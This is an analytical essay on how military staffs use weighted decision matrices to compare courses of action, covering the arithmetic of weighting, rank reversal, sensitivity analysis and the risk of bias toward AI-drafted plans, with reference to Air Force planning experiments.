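# Weighted decision matrices and structured comparison of military courses of action as checks on bias toward AI-proposed plans

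## How staffs compare courses of action, and where an AI draft enters

In military planning, a course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for accomplishing a mission. A staff normally drafts several and tests each against the enemy reactions it expects. It then scores them on criteria such as speed or expected losses and adds up the scores in a table called a decision matrix. Some criteria matter more than others, so the staff may multiply each criterion's scores by a weight before adding them. The commander then chooses a COA, usually after receiving the staff's recommendation.

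Armed forces teach this procedure partly as a protection against bias, to keep a staff from drifting towards a plan that somebody liked at the start. AI systems now draft some of these plans. In a 2025 experiment they did so in under a minute, and the US military has since fielded tools that give commanders machine-generated options. An AI-proposed course of action (COA) is one that an AI system drafted and somebody has put before the staff. It can go through the same wargame and matrix as any other COA. Who sets each part of the procedure, and when, strongly affects whether the staff compares that plan with its alternatives or only documents a choice it had already made.

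### The planning sequence

The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook of techniques, describes its seven steps. The doctrine itself is in FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which took over the planning chapters of an older field manual.

When a staff receives a mission, it works out what higher headquarters has ordered, what forces and time are available, and what the enemy can do. This mission analysis ends in a briefing, where the commander normally issues planning guidance. The guidance may name courses of action for the staff to examine, and it may rule others out. The commander can therefore legitimately favour an option before anyone has drafted a plan.

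COA development comes next. Planners place units on a sketch map, give them tasks and purposes, and write a short statement of how the operation should unfold. They then check whether each draft is feasible with the resources available, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable to the problem, distinguishable from the other drafts, and complete. They change or discard drafts that fail. Planners mostly screen the drafts one at a time, and passing means only that a plan could work.

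The staff then wargames the remaining COAs, playing each plan against the enemy in turns of action, reaction and counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy and should try to win. For a moderately trained staff, the Army estimates 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each further turn. At that rate, two turns take an hour and a half to two hours for one plan, and four and a half to six hours for three. The Army considers it ineffective to play three plans through several turns each when only three hours are available. Faster drafting does not shorten the wargame unless software runs that too, so a staff in a hurry may end up with more plans than it can wargame.

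The staff then compares the plans on the criteria and recommends one. The matrix is not binding, and the commander may accept the recommended plan, modify it, reject all the plans or give the staff a different one. After the commander decides, the remaining work is writing the order.

In the Army's procedure, the chief of staff, the executive officer or the lead planner normally proposes the criteria and the weights. One of these officers also runs the wargame as its "unbiased controller". If the staff cannot agree on a recommendation, the chief of staff or executive officer picks one. In a small headquarters, one person may do all of this. If that person also brought in the AI draft, the procedure depends heavily on that officer's impartiality.

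### Who fixes the criteria, and when

An evaluation criterion is a stated quality on which the staff judges every course of action. A U.S. Army guide says each criterion should have a short title, a definition, a unit of measure, a benchmark that marks the desired value, and a "formula" stating whether more or less is better. One sample criterion is casualties over the whole operation, where fewer is better and the benchmark is 136. A precise definition leaves less room for a generous score later. For example, counting the tanks that attack at the decisive point is a better measure of mass than counting platoons, because a platoon count doesn't specify where or when those platoons fight.

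The commander adjusts the proposed criteria and weights from experience and approves them at the mission analysis briefing or shortly afterwards, before the staff develops courses of action. According to the Army, settling criteria this early "helps to eliminate a source of bias" before the analysis and comparison. The US Government Accountability Office's *AOA Process Reliability Assessment* applies the same idea to purchasing. It looks for weighted criteria that an agency set beforehand, so that nobody runs the analysis with a "pre-determined solution in mind".

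In practice, the Army's deadline is less strict. The standard agenda for briefing finished drafts to the commander includes "refined" evaluation criteria, so some revision after the plans exist is normal. The Marine Corps sets its criteria later. In Marine Corps University's training lesson *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a commander names them during COA development, just before the wargame: tempo, risk, logistic support, political considerations, the enemy's centres of gravity and friendly casualties. The commander gives no units for any of them.

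NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect in June, goes further by letting the commander modify the selection criteria when reviewing the tentative courses of action (COAs). NATO asks planners to use the same criteria and weights for every plan, but lets the commander choose whether to compare plans using free text, one-word ratings, numbers or ranks. Under the doctrine, wargame results "do not validate or invalidate a COA" and serve as data points on risk and opportunity.

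A staff can have good reason to revise its evaluation criteria late. It learns about the problem while drafting plans, and may find that a criterion that looked important at the outset does not distinguish between them. The Army considers such a criterion no help to the decision maker. But a revision made to rescue a favoured plan can look identical afterwards to an honest one.

The early deadline also worked partly because drafting was slow. An officer with a fast drafting tool can produce a full plan during mission analysis, before the commander has approved any criteria. The people who write the criteria may then have already seen a plan they like, even if everyone followed the sequence.

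### A small matrix, filled in

Suppose a staff compares three plans on the Army's three sample criteria, and an AI proposed one of them, COA 1. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the raw result, taken from the wargame or the plan itself, followed by the staff's ranking, with 1 as the best.

| Criterion | COA 1 (AI-proposed) | COA 2 | COA 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties (fewer is better) | 120: rank 2 | 100: rank 1 | 150: rank 3 |
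| Tempo: hours before the enemy reaches a set line (more is better) | 5: rank 1 | 4: rank 2 | 2: rank 3 |
| Complexity: changes to the grouping of units (fewer is better) | 6: rank 2 | 9: rank 3 | 4: rank 1 |
| Total with equal weights | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Total with casualties weighted 3 | 9 | 8 | 13 |

The staff ranks the plans in each row, then adds the ranks in each column. With equal weights, the AI-proposed plan (COA 1) has 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, the lowest total, and wins. If the commander has ruled that casualties count three times as much as either of the other criteria, the staff multiplies the casualty ranks by 3 before adding. COA 1 then has 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 and COA 2 has 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, so COA 2 wins on the same results.

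Besides ranking plans, staffs can use the U.S. Army's method of giving each plan a plus or a minus on each criterion. Measured against the Army's sample benchmarks (136 casualties, 3 hours, 7 changes), COA 1 gets +3, COA 2 gets +1 and COA 3 gets −1. Under another method, relative value, the worst raw result on a criterion scores 0, the best scores 100, and the rest fall in proportion. COA 1's 120 casualties score 60 because they lie three-fifths of the way from the worst result, 150, to the best, 100. The unweighted totals for the three COAs are 220, 167 and 100, and the highest total wins. The Army warns that with simple scoring from 1 to 10, adding the scores for fuel and casualties can end up treating one gallon as equal to one casualty.

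The Army describes COA comparison as "an objective process" and the decision matrix as the best way to present and compare the information. It also concedes that no best way to score exists and calls the matrix a starting point for dialogue between commander and staff. Marine Corps University's lesson *6-16 Rank Comparison* makes a stronger claim, that ranking each plan within each criterion "minimizes perceptual bias and intuitive insight", but offers no evidence for it. The lesson also groups intuitive insight with bias, though insight is not obviously a fault that a procedure should remove, and both the Army and NATO tell commanders to use their experience and judgment when they choose.

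A more defensible claim is that the matrix requires a staff to assess every plan on every criterion, including those on which the favourite does badly. This is useful, but the staff still chooses the criteria and the plans. Lance Brender, a retired major who has taught the process, describes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025) staffs that habitually produce one directed plan "with two throwaways". Benchmarks offer some protection against this, since a plan that beats weak alternatives can still miss an absolute standard.

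People often set weights badly even when they don't favour a particular course of action. Writing in *Army Chemical Review*, Captain Jonathan Schropfer called improper weighting a common mistake. In April 2016, the U.S. Army corrected errors in the weighting instructions in its own manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014).

A finished matrix also doesn't show how the staff arrived at it. If a staff approves the triple weight for casualties in advance, sees COA 2 come out ahead, and goes back to equal weights, the commander receives the same table as from a staff that used equal weights all along.

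### Anchoring, and what a draft gains by coming first

In psychology, anchoring is the pull of a first proposal or number on later judgments. Debiasing is any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error like this. When the Army asks staffs to set criteria early, or the Marine Corps asks them to use ranks, each is recommending a debiasing technique, whether or not it uses that term.

A comparison is genuine if the favoured option would have lost had the evidence about the options been different. This is a better test of whether structured comparison works than counting how often the AI plan wins, because the AI plan may be the best one. A staff that chooses the plan it liked all along may still have made a genuine comparison, and filling in every cell of a matrix does not guarantee that it made one.

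An AI-proposed COA may be especially likely to bias the comparison. If it arrives first, the staff may come to describe the other plans by how they differ from it, and may choose criteria from among the qualities it happens to display. The Army expects a finished COA to include a sketch, a grouping of units under headquarters, and a written statement that covers fires, protection, sustainment and risk. Software can produce all of these at once, while a rival plan that officers are drafting by hand still has gaps, which look like weaknesses of the plan in a wargame. The AI draft is also fluent, and a reader short of time can easily mistake smooth prose for sound planning.

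These are conjectures about a mechanism, and it would take experiments to show how strongly AI advice sways people. Staffs could also lean against the AI's plan. Officers who distrust software may score its plan lower, and a complete plan gives critics more to attack than a sketchy one does. That would also be a bias by the same standard, because better evidence for the AI-proposed COA would not have changed the result.

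### The Nellis sprint

The US Air Force has published figures on how quickly and how well AI tools draft courses of action, based on a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Deb Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of the third experiment, DASH 3. It took place in September 2025 at an unclassified site in Las Vegas that belongs to the Shadow Operations Center-Nellis, a squadron that runs such experiments. Six industry teams and one team from the center worked with American, Canadian and British operators to produce what the Air Force calls battle courses of action, which are sequences of steps for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base.

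The AI tools produced plans in under one minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The best of them reached 97 percent "viability and tactical validity". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. The accompanying claim of "up to 90%" faster is, if anything, low, since going from 19 minutes to one saves about 95 percent of the time. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

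Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, gave several caveats about the results in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training that involved several services, such as protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel. They allowed one hour and kept the operators under pressure. Most participants knew Air Force air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real performance data are classified, everyone worked from unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

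Ohlund said the company behind the 97 percent tool had also "normalized all the data" beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing so that its software could process them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the framework Ohlund's team uses to reach an executable plan.

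Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, qualify the comparison by noting that the vendor prepared the data and that the whole exercise was only a two-week sprint. Henley mentions neither point. The Air Force published a two-week figure for the previous round, DASH 2. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was as accurate as people "despite only two weeks of development", and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Major General Robert Claude, speaking about the same round, expected a human to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure the plans were viable.

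The software went from parity with people to twice their rate of valid plans within one year's series. Better tools probably explain part of that gain, but the unfamiliar problems and prepared data could also explain a good deal of it, and the published figures don't separate these causes. The headline also compares the best machine result with a typical human one. A fair comparison would use the best tool and the best human team, or the average of each.

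The more important limit for comparing plans is that the 97 percent measures only viability, which Richards and Arrington describe as whether a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the composition of the force. In the Army's sequence, staffs check this during screening, before they compare plans, so a draft can pass and still be the worst of three viable plans. If about half of the hand-made drafts cannot work, an AI-proposed COA will often win because its rivals are bad, and a staff that picks it need not be biased. Someone who counts only the wins cannot tell this case from deference to the machine.

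AI tools can also produce far more plans than a staff will wargame. In DASH 2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person or software has to cut these to a handful before the formal comparison starts, and the doctrine on criteria and weights gives little guidance on that cut beyond the five screening questions. If one tool supplies both the favourite and the alternatives, the matrix may compare three versions of the same idea.

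In Henley's article, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a sceptic, called some of the AI output "about 80% solutions" and valued it as a starting point. Starting from a draft is a sensible way to save time, but it could also lead to anchoring, because an officer who repairs the last fifth of a draft is not drawing up a different plan. The Air Force has not reported whether operators who started from an AI draft ended up closer to it than they would have unaided. Finding out would take a control group working on the same problems without the draft.

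### Tools in service

MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, a set of AI agents working under human supervision to support operational planning and targeting, on June 25, 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department's digital and AI office leads the project with three regional commands, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra. The announcement is mainly about targeting and battle management, where decisions come much faster than in the seven-step process. In it, the department promises that the network will not select or strike targets by itself.

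Palantir also supplies the Maven Smart System, which was already in use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target and then compares the available strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is a small decision matrix, but in the demonstrations the software supplies the criteria, whereas in a headquarters the commander approves them. Palantir's documentation also lists "AI-enabled deliberate planning" among the system's capabilities. In August 2026, as Richards and Arrington note, the department added ChatGPT Mil to its GenAI.mil platform for document-heavy planning and logistics work, which gives staff officers outside targeting cells access to a general language model.

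Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports a Defense Department intelligence security official as saying that many offices are letting people build their own agents and that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge. A staff may therefore receive a draft from a tool whose performance nobody has checked.

The official assurance for Agent Network is that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". A commander who approves the only finished plan meets that standard without comparing anything. A stricter test, for any staff that picks the AI-proposed COA, is whether the evidence shows that it could have lost. In the matrix above, if the wargame had shown the enemy reaching the set line after three hours under COA 1 instead of five, then with equal weights COA 1's total would rise to 6 and COA 2's would fall to 5.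 The AI-proposed plan would lose, provided that the officer playing the enemy was free to produce that result and nobody changed the weights afterwards.

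## What the arithmetic of weighted scoring can guarantee

Once a staff has fixed its criteria, scores and weights, arithmetic determines the totals, and nobody's preference for a plan can change them. This protects a comparison only while the inputs stay fixed. When plans are closely matched, shifting two or three percent of the total weight between criteria can change the winner, and the staff can find that shift with a short calculation.

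### The weighted sum and what it assumes

For each plan x, a decision matrix computes

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

where v₁(x) is the plan's score on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on through all n criteria. Analysts usually scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this the additive value model and describe it as the most common model in their field. Both worked in the systems engineering department at West Point, the US Army's academy.

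The scores have to be on comparable scales. Suppose a staff scores casualties from 0 to 100 and tempo from 0 to 5, and gives them equal weights. The casualty scores will decide nearly every comparison because the numbers are bigger. *From DECMAT to SquidMat*, which describes matrix software at CAS³, a US Army staff school, identifies this as a weakness of weighted sums. SquidMat, the newer program, converts every column to z-scores by subtracting the column's average from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation.

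Criteria also must not count the same thing twice. "Tempo" and "surprise" may both reward a fast approach march, so a staff that lists both counts speed twice without deciding to. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British government's appraisal manual, the Green Book, tells analysts to look for correlated scores as a sign of double counting. It advises against dropping a criterion because of correlation alone, since two criteria can be correlated without one causing the other.

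The formula also assumes constant trade-offs. If a commander would accept ten more casualties to gain an hour, that must be true whether fuel is plentiful or nearly gone. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), a British civil service handbook, tells analysts to take notice when somebody answers "it depends". If an officer can't value speed without first asking about fuel, the trade-off isn't constant. Redefining the criteria is usually simpler than switching to another formula. A staff could replace speed and fuel with the number of hours a force can hold the line before the enemy arrives.

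A weighted sum also lets a very good score on one criterion make up for a terrible score on another. If some level of loss is unacceptable whatever the benefit, the staff has to reject plans that exceed it before adding up the scores. The Army's screening for acceptable cost and risk rejects some of these plans.

When these assumptions hold, a plan that scores worse than the same rival on every criterion cannot win under any weights. Adding a third plan also cannot change the order of the first two if the staff scores all three on fixed scales. Ranks are not fixed scales, and neither are the Army's "relative values", which depend on the best and worst plans being compared.

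### What a weight measures

People tend to set weights by asking how important each criterion is. Parnell and Trainor object that importance weights have no mathematical definition. A weight multiplies scores, so its effect depends on how widely those scores vary. In the Green Book supplement's example of buying a family car, safety matters a great deal but should count for little in the choice if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The supplement therefore forbids weights based on importance alone. An Army staff breaks this rule if it triples the weight of casualties because casualties matter most.

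In swing weighting, the commander sets each weight by the value of moving from the worst available result to the best. The three plans in the earlier matrix had these results:

| | Casualties | Hours gained | Regroupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA 1 (AI-proposed) | 120 | 5 | 6 |
| COA 2 | 100 | 4 | 9 |
| COA 3 | 150 | 2 | 4 |

The commander imagines a plan with the worst result on every criterion (150 casualties, 2 hours, 9 regroupings) and picks the one improvement most worth having. If that is cutting casualties from 150 to 100, that swing gets 100 points. The commander then judges the swing from 2 hours to 5 to be worth 60 points and the swing from 9 regroupings to 4 to be worth 40. Dividing the points by their total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With relative values from 0 to 100 on each criterion, COA 1 scores 72, COA 2 scores 70 and COA 3 scores 20.

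If the staff removes COA 3, which had no chance of winning, casualties range only from 100 to 120, and COA 1's relative value for casualties falls from 60 to 0. If the staff then recalculates the scores with the old weights, COA 1 and COA 2 tie at 50 each, even though neither plan has changed. The casualty weight of 0.5 reflected the value of avoiding 50 casualties, but the staff is now applying it to a difference of 20.

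If the commander instead judges the new swings at the same rates, saving 20 casualties is worth 40 points, one hour is worth 20 and three regroupings are worth 24. COA 1 then has 44 points and COA 2 has 40. The original totals were 144 and 140 before the staff divided by 200, so COA 1 still leads by four points.

The Army wants weights settled before anyone drafts a plan, but the ranges those weights depend on come from the plans. One way out, described by the Government Analysis Function, is to define the range of interest on each criterion independently of the options. A staff could agree during mission analysis to score casualties on a range from 50 to 200, and the commander could weight that swing before seeing a draft. The staff would then score later plans on a scale that does not depend on them.

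Parnell and Trainor place each criterion in a grid, with its importance along the top and its range of variation down the side. Weights must decrease from the high-importance, high-variation corner to the opposite one. The grid also records the reason for each weight, which other weighting methods don't do. The Army used it in its 2005 study of base closures, which applied one model to about 100 installations. Three experienced analysts needed several hours to construct that grid. A staff in the middle of an operation seldom has that time, although asking which criterion they would choose first to swing from worst to best takes only minutes. Parnell and Trainor also found that students who say they understand swing weights go back to importance alone when they set weights themselves.

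### Ranks and the weight that decides everything

When a staff uses ranks and the lowest total wins, a more important criterion still needs a larger weight. Schropfer explains that the weight multiplies the penalty for ranking lower, so a small weight, which can seem natural when low totals win, would reduce the criterion's influence.

Schropfer (2016) illustrates the mistake with two plans and two criteria. COA A ranks first on the more important criterion and second on the other, and COA B does the reverse. If the important criterion has a weight of 2, A totals 2 + 2 = 4 and B totals 4 + 1 = 5, so A wins. If the staff puts the 2 on the less important criterion, A totals 5 and B totals 4. (The printed table gives B's weighted rank on the first criterion as 2, but the printed total needs a 4.)

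Schropfer also warns against weighting one criterion so heavily that the others stop mattering. In the third example, the weights are 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the lower total wins. A ranks first on the top criterion and B ranks first on the other three, yet both total 18, and the staff breaks the tie in favour of the plan that leads on the top criterion. With a top weight of 5, B wins with 16 to A's 17. Schropfer requires the highest weight to be at least 1 less than the sum of the others.

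Let the top criterion have weight w and the other weights add up to S. In the worst case for a plan A that leads on the top criterion, it ranks second to plan B on every other criterion. A's total is then w + 2S and B's is 2w + S. A has the lower total whenever w is greater than S, so the top criterion alone decides between the two plans. If w equals S, they can tie, and if w is smaller, the other criteria together can outweigh the top one. With more plans the threshold rises, because a plan can fall more than one place behind on a criterion. For n plans, a criterion is certain to decide the winner if its weight exceeds (n − 1) × S.

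Schropfer notes that staffs break the rule most often with three or fewer criteria, where weighting any one of them exceeds the limit. Obeying the rule doesn't help much there either. With two plans, three criteria and no tied ranks, if each weight is smaller than the other two combined, the plan that leads on two criteria always wins, so weights of 4, 3 and 2 give the same winner as equal weights. If one weight is larger than the other two combined, the plan that leads on that criterion always wins.

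This happens because ranks discard the size of each difference. In an example from *From DECMAT to SquidMat*, one runner finishes ten seconds ahead of the next, who finishes one second ahead of the third. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3, as if the gaps were equal. Z-scores reflect the relative size of the gaps when there are three or more plans. With only two, the better plan always gets the same positive score and the worse plan the same negative score, however far apart they are. The paper calls weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 "a decent spread", but with two plans, the one that is better on the criterion weighted 8 wins even if it is worse on the other three, because their weights add up to only 7.

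### A throwaway option that changes the winner

A staff that scores plans by rank can reverse the result by adding a plan that has no chance of winning. Suppose the first criterion has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 2, and plan A leads on the first and plan B on the second.

| | First criterion (weight 3) | Second criterion (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rank 1 | rank 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
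| B | rank 2 | rank 1 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Plan A beats plan B, 7 to 8, because the lower total wins. Someone then adds plan C, which ranks last on the first criterion and between B and A on the second.

| | First criterion (weight 3) | Second criterion (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | rank 1 | rank 3 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| B | rank 2 | rank 1 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| C | rank 3 | rank 2 | 9 + 4 = 13 |

B now wins because C moves A down a place on the second criterion, which lowers A's score by two points. The weights, A and B are unchanged, and C finishes far behind.

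In this case B beats C on both criteria, so A would still have won if the staff had first removed every dominated plan (one that a single rival beats on everything). But C would survive that check if it beat B on even one minor criterion. Suppose there are three criteria with weights 6, 4 and 1, and A ranks ahead of B on the first and third. With only these two plans, A wins by 15 to 18, since the lower total wins. Now suppose the staff adds a plan C that ranks last on the first criterion, between B and A on the second, and first on the third. C totals 27, but B now beats A by 19 to 20. An officer with software that drafts hundreds of plans could quickly find a suitable C.

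Thomas Saaty, who devised a rival method called the Analytic Hierarchy Process, argues that such reversals are sometimes right. *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* gives an example he takes from a colleague, in which a company prefers Jack to Susan only because Jack has the computer skills it needs. The company then hires John, who has the same skills but is not as good as Jack. Jack's skills are no longer scarce, so the company now prefers Susan. This works because the company employs all three people. A commander carries out one plan and discards the rest, so C's existence doesn't change the value of A's speed. If studying C teaches the staff something about A or B, they should change a score and give the reason. Saaty also grants that adding an option doesn't change the order of the existing ones when people rate each option against standards set beforehand.

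### Three plans, each of which can win

Numerical scores on fixed scales avoid these reversals, but a staff must still choose the weights. Suppose the staff has scored three plans from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and plan A is the one the AI proposed.

| | Speed | Protection | Sustainment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (AI-proposed) | 80 | 40 | 50 | 56.7 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 40 | 55.0 |
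| C | 40 | 50 | 85 | 58.3 |

C wins when the three criteria have equal weights. If speed has weight s and the other two criteria split the remainder evenly, A's total is 45 + 35s and C's is 67.5 − 27.5s. The totals are equal when s is 0.36, and A wins when s is higher. Raising speed's weight from 33 to 37 percent therefore changes the winner, and few commanders could say which of those weights is right.

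Sensitivity analysis tests how far weights or scores must change before a different plan wins. DECMAT, the older CAS³ program, moved each weight up and down by 3 to see whether the answer changed. SquidMat calculates every weight at which it changes. Doing the same here, with the other two criteria always sharing the rest equally, gives:

| Criterion whose weight changes | Winner |
|---|---|
| Speed | C below 0.36, A above |
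| Protection | A below 0.20, C from 0.20 to 0.41, B above |
| Sustainment | B below 0.20, A from 0.20 to 0.30, C above |

A commander who sees this table knows that C's win is fragile. In *Enhancing the military decision making process with a simple multi-attribute scoring heuristic*, Nunn (2010) criticised the Army's comparison method and proposed a replacement that includes such an analysis. But changing one weight at a time can make a result look sturdier than it is. In the table, speed must gain 2.7 points out of 100 before A wins, but just over 2.2 is enough if the weight comes only from sustainment, where C is strongest. Weights of 36, 33 and 31 percent would therefore make A the winner without looking any more suspicious than equal weights.

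Scores need the same testing as weights. If C's sustainment score were 80 instead of 85, C and A would tie under equal weights. A worked example in the Green Book supplement unintentionally shows how much scores can matter. Option C overtakes Option A, 83 to 82.5, when the weights change, but Option C's score on the first criterion also changes, from 40 in one table to 80 in the next, without explanation. With the original 40, Option A would have stayed ahead under the new weights, 82.5 to 75.

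### Which plans some set of weights can elect

Some plans cannot win under any set of weights. A plan can come first or tie for first under some set of weights exactly when no mixture of the other plans scores higher on every criterion. A mixture is an average of the other plans' scores, such as 60 percent of A's and 40 percent of B's. It is used for the proof and is not a plan anyone would carry out.

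If a mixture beats plan D on every criterion, its weighted total is higher than D's under any weights. The mixture's total is an average of the other plans' totals, so at least one of those plans must also outscore D. Proving the converse requires linear programming duality. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* applies it to sets of weights limited by any linear rules, such as "speed counts at least as much as protection". If a plan cannot win under any permitted weights, the calculation produces the mixture that beats it.

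Any plan that is best on even one criterion can therefore win, since a staff could put all the weight on that criterion. In this example, A, B and C are each best on at least one criterion, and requiring every criterion to have at least 20 percent of the weight does not rule out any of them.

An all-round plan can lose under every set of weights. Suppose a fourth plan, D, scores 56 on speed, protection and sustainment. It comes second on every criterion, and no other plan beats it on all three. But a mixture of 31.6 percent A, 38.7 percent B and 29.7 percent C scores about 56.5 on each criterion, so whatever the weights, at least one of those plans outscores D. If the staff instead uses ranks with equal weights, D wins with a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, against 8 for each of the others.

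A commander who fears a weak point more than a modest average could sensibly prefer D. The weighted sum cannot represent that preference, because it always lets strength in one place compensate for weakness in another. A staff officer who wanted to keep D from winning could do so without changing the weights, by choosing points over ranks. The Army's guide includes both methods.

### Finding the weights

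A computer can find winning weights by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity subject to linear limits. To test whether A can win, it looks for the weights that give the largest lead t, subject to

w₁[v₁(A) − v₁(X)] + … + wₙ[vₙ(A) − vₙ(X)] ≥ t for every rival X

with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. If the largest possible t is positive, A can win outright. In the example it is 30, reached by giving speed all the weight.

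No staff could credibly present those weights. Someone engaged in weight tuning (changing weights, criteria or scores after seeing their effect, so that a chosen plan wins) would want the smallest change that works. *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) formulates this problem as a program that starts from honest weights and minimises the sum of the changes to them, subject to the chosen option reaching the desired rank. To handle any rank, the program includes a yes-or-no variable for each rival, recording whether that rival is ahead. For first place, all these variables must be "no", so ordinary linear programming is enough. From equal weights in the example, it finds the 2.2-point transfer from sustainment to speed. To put B first, it finds a transfer of just under five points from sustainment to protection.

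Dong and colleagues tested their method on real data for 50 universities, scored on six measures such as Nobel Prizes and published papers. One university could rank anywhere from 1st to 47th depending on the weights, but only two of the 50 could reach first place under any weights. Moving another university from 18th to 8th required putting about three-quarters of the weight on the number of indexed papers, and no weights could move one group of four from 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th to places 3 to 6. Tuning the weights therefore has limits, and large moves often need weights that look odd. These limits give less protection to a staff comparing three good plans, because the plans are few and close together.

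Other decision procedures can be manipulated in similar ways. *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to groups, where the manipulator tries to minimize the cost of getting members to revise their weights. *Almost optimal manipulation of a pair of alternatives* (2023) deals with tables of pairwise judgments, which record how strongly people prefer each option to each of the others. It finds approximately the smallest change that makes two options tie, after which a slight change to one judgment decides which ranks higher. It also proposes an index of how hard it is to swap two options, which an auditor could use as easily as a manipulator.

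As a defence, Dong and colleagues test ordered weighted averaging, which attaches weights to a plan's best score, second-best score and so on, regardless of which criteria those scores come from. In their simulations, rankings moved much less as the weights changed. With this method, no choice of weights can rank A or B above C, because the sorted scores are 80, 50 and 40 for A, 75, 50 and 40 for B, and 85, 50 and 40 for C. But few commanders would accept a method that treats 85 for sustainment as better than 80 for speed and doesn't let them rule that speed matters more.

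The same calculation can also show when someone is changing the weights to keep a plan in first place. Suppose the wargame goes badly for A and the staff cuts its speed score from 80 to 60. A can still win, but speed now needs more than 56 percent of the weight instead of 36, with the rest split evenly. If the commander approved 36 percent beforehand and the staff kept a record, a 20-point increase is easy to spot and would be hard to justify. Officers can also adjust the scores instead of the weights, and a language model could search for a winning combination on request.

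### How much of the weight space each plan wins

Another way to describe a result is by each plan's weight-space share, the fraction of all possible weight sets under which that plan wins. In the example, the shares are about 33 percent for A, 27 percent for B and 39 percent for C. They do not sum to 100 because of rounding.

*SMAA* (Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen, 1998) introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, which doesn't require decision makers to state their weights. The method calculates the share of possible weights that would rank each option first, called the option's "acceptability index". A simple way to estimate the index is to draw many thousands of weight sets at random and count how often each option wins. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the analysis to every rank. The same random drawing can cover uncertain scores, which makes it suitable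 for wargame results, since these are rarely exact.

A commander who sees 33, 27 and 39 percent can see that the matrix has not produced a clear winner. Reporting only that C leads with 58.3 would hide this. The shares are not probabilities that a plan is best, because they treat every set of weights as equally reasonable, including sets that give almost no weight to casualties or protection.

Suppose the commander says only that speed counts at least as much as protection, and protection at least as much as sustainment. A then wins with about 95 percent of the weight sets that fit this order, B with about 5 percent, and C, the winner with equal weights, with less than half of one percent. Fixing the order of the criteria early therefore removes most of the room for later tuning, even if nobody agrees on exact numbers. But whoever proposes the order has largely picked the plan, so the order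 needs to be set before the plans are drafted.

### When rough weights are good enough

One reply to worries about weights is that they often matter very little. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews studies in which people and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as students' grades or psychiatric diagnoses. In one study, a university admissions committee's ratings of graduate students had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings that teachers later gave them. A formula that gave equal weights to test scores, earlier grades and college quality reached 0.48. Weights chosen at random, with only their direction fixed, averaged 0.39, and weights fitted statistically to past data reached 0.38 on new cases. Equal weights beat the average human judge in all five studies that the paper tabulates.

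Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing which factors to consider but bad at combining them. This supports using a matrix instead of an overall impression, even when nobody can defend the exact weights. It also supports equal weights as a default, because an officer would have to justify any departure from them and would find it harder to choose weights that favour a particular plan unnoticed.

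The result depends on conditions that a choice between plans often fails to meet. A staff can meet two of them by putting the scores on a common scale and making sure everyone knows which direction is better on each criterion. But the insensitivity to weights holds only when the criteria are not negatively correlated. Dawes gives the case of two uncorrelated measures, X and Y, where the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so it makes little difference which measure gets the double weight. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the correlation between the totals drops to 0.50. In the example with speed, protection and sustainment, every pair of criteria has a correlation between −0.44 and −0.53.

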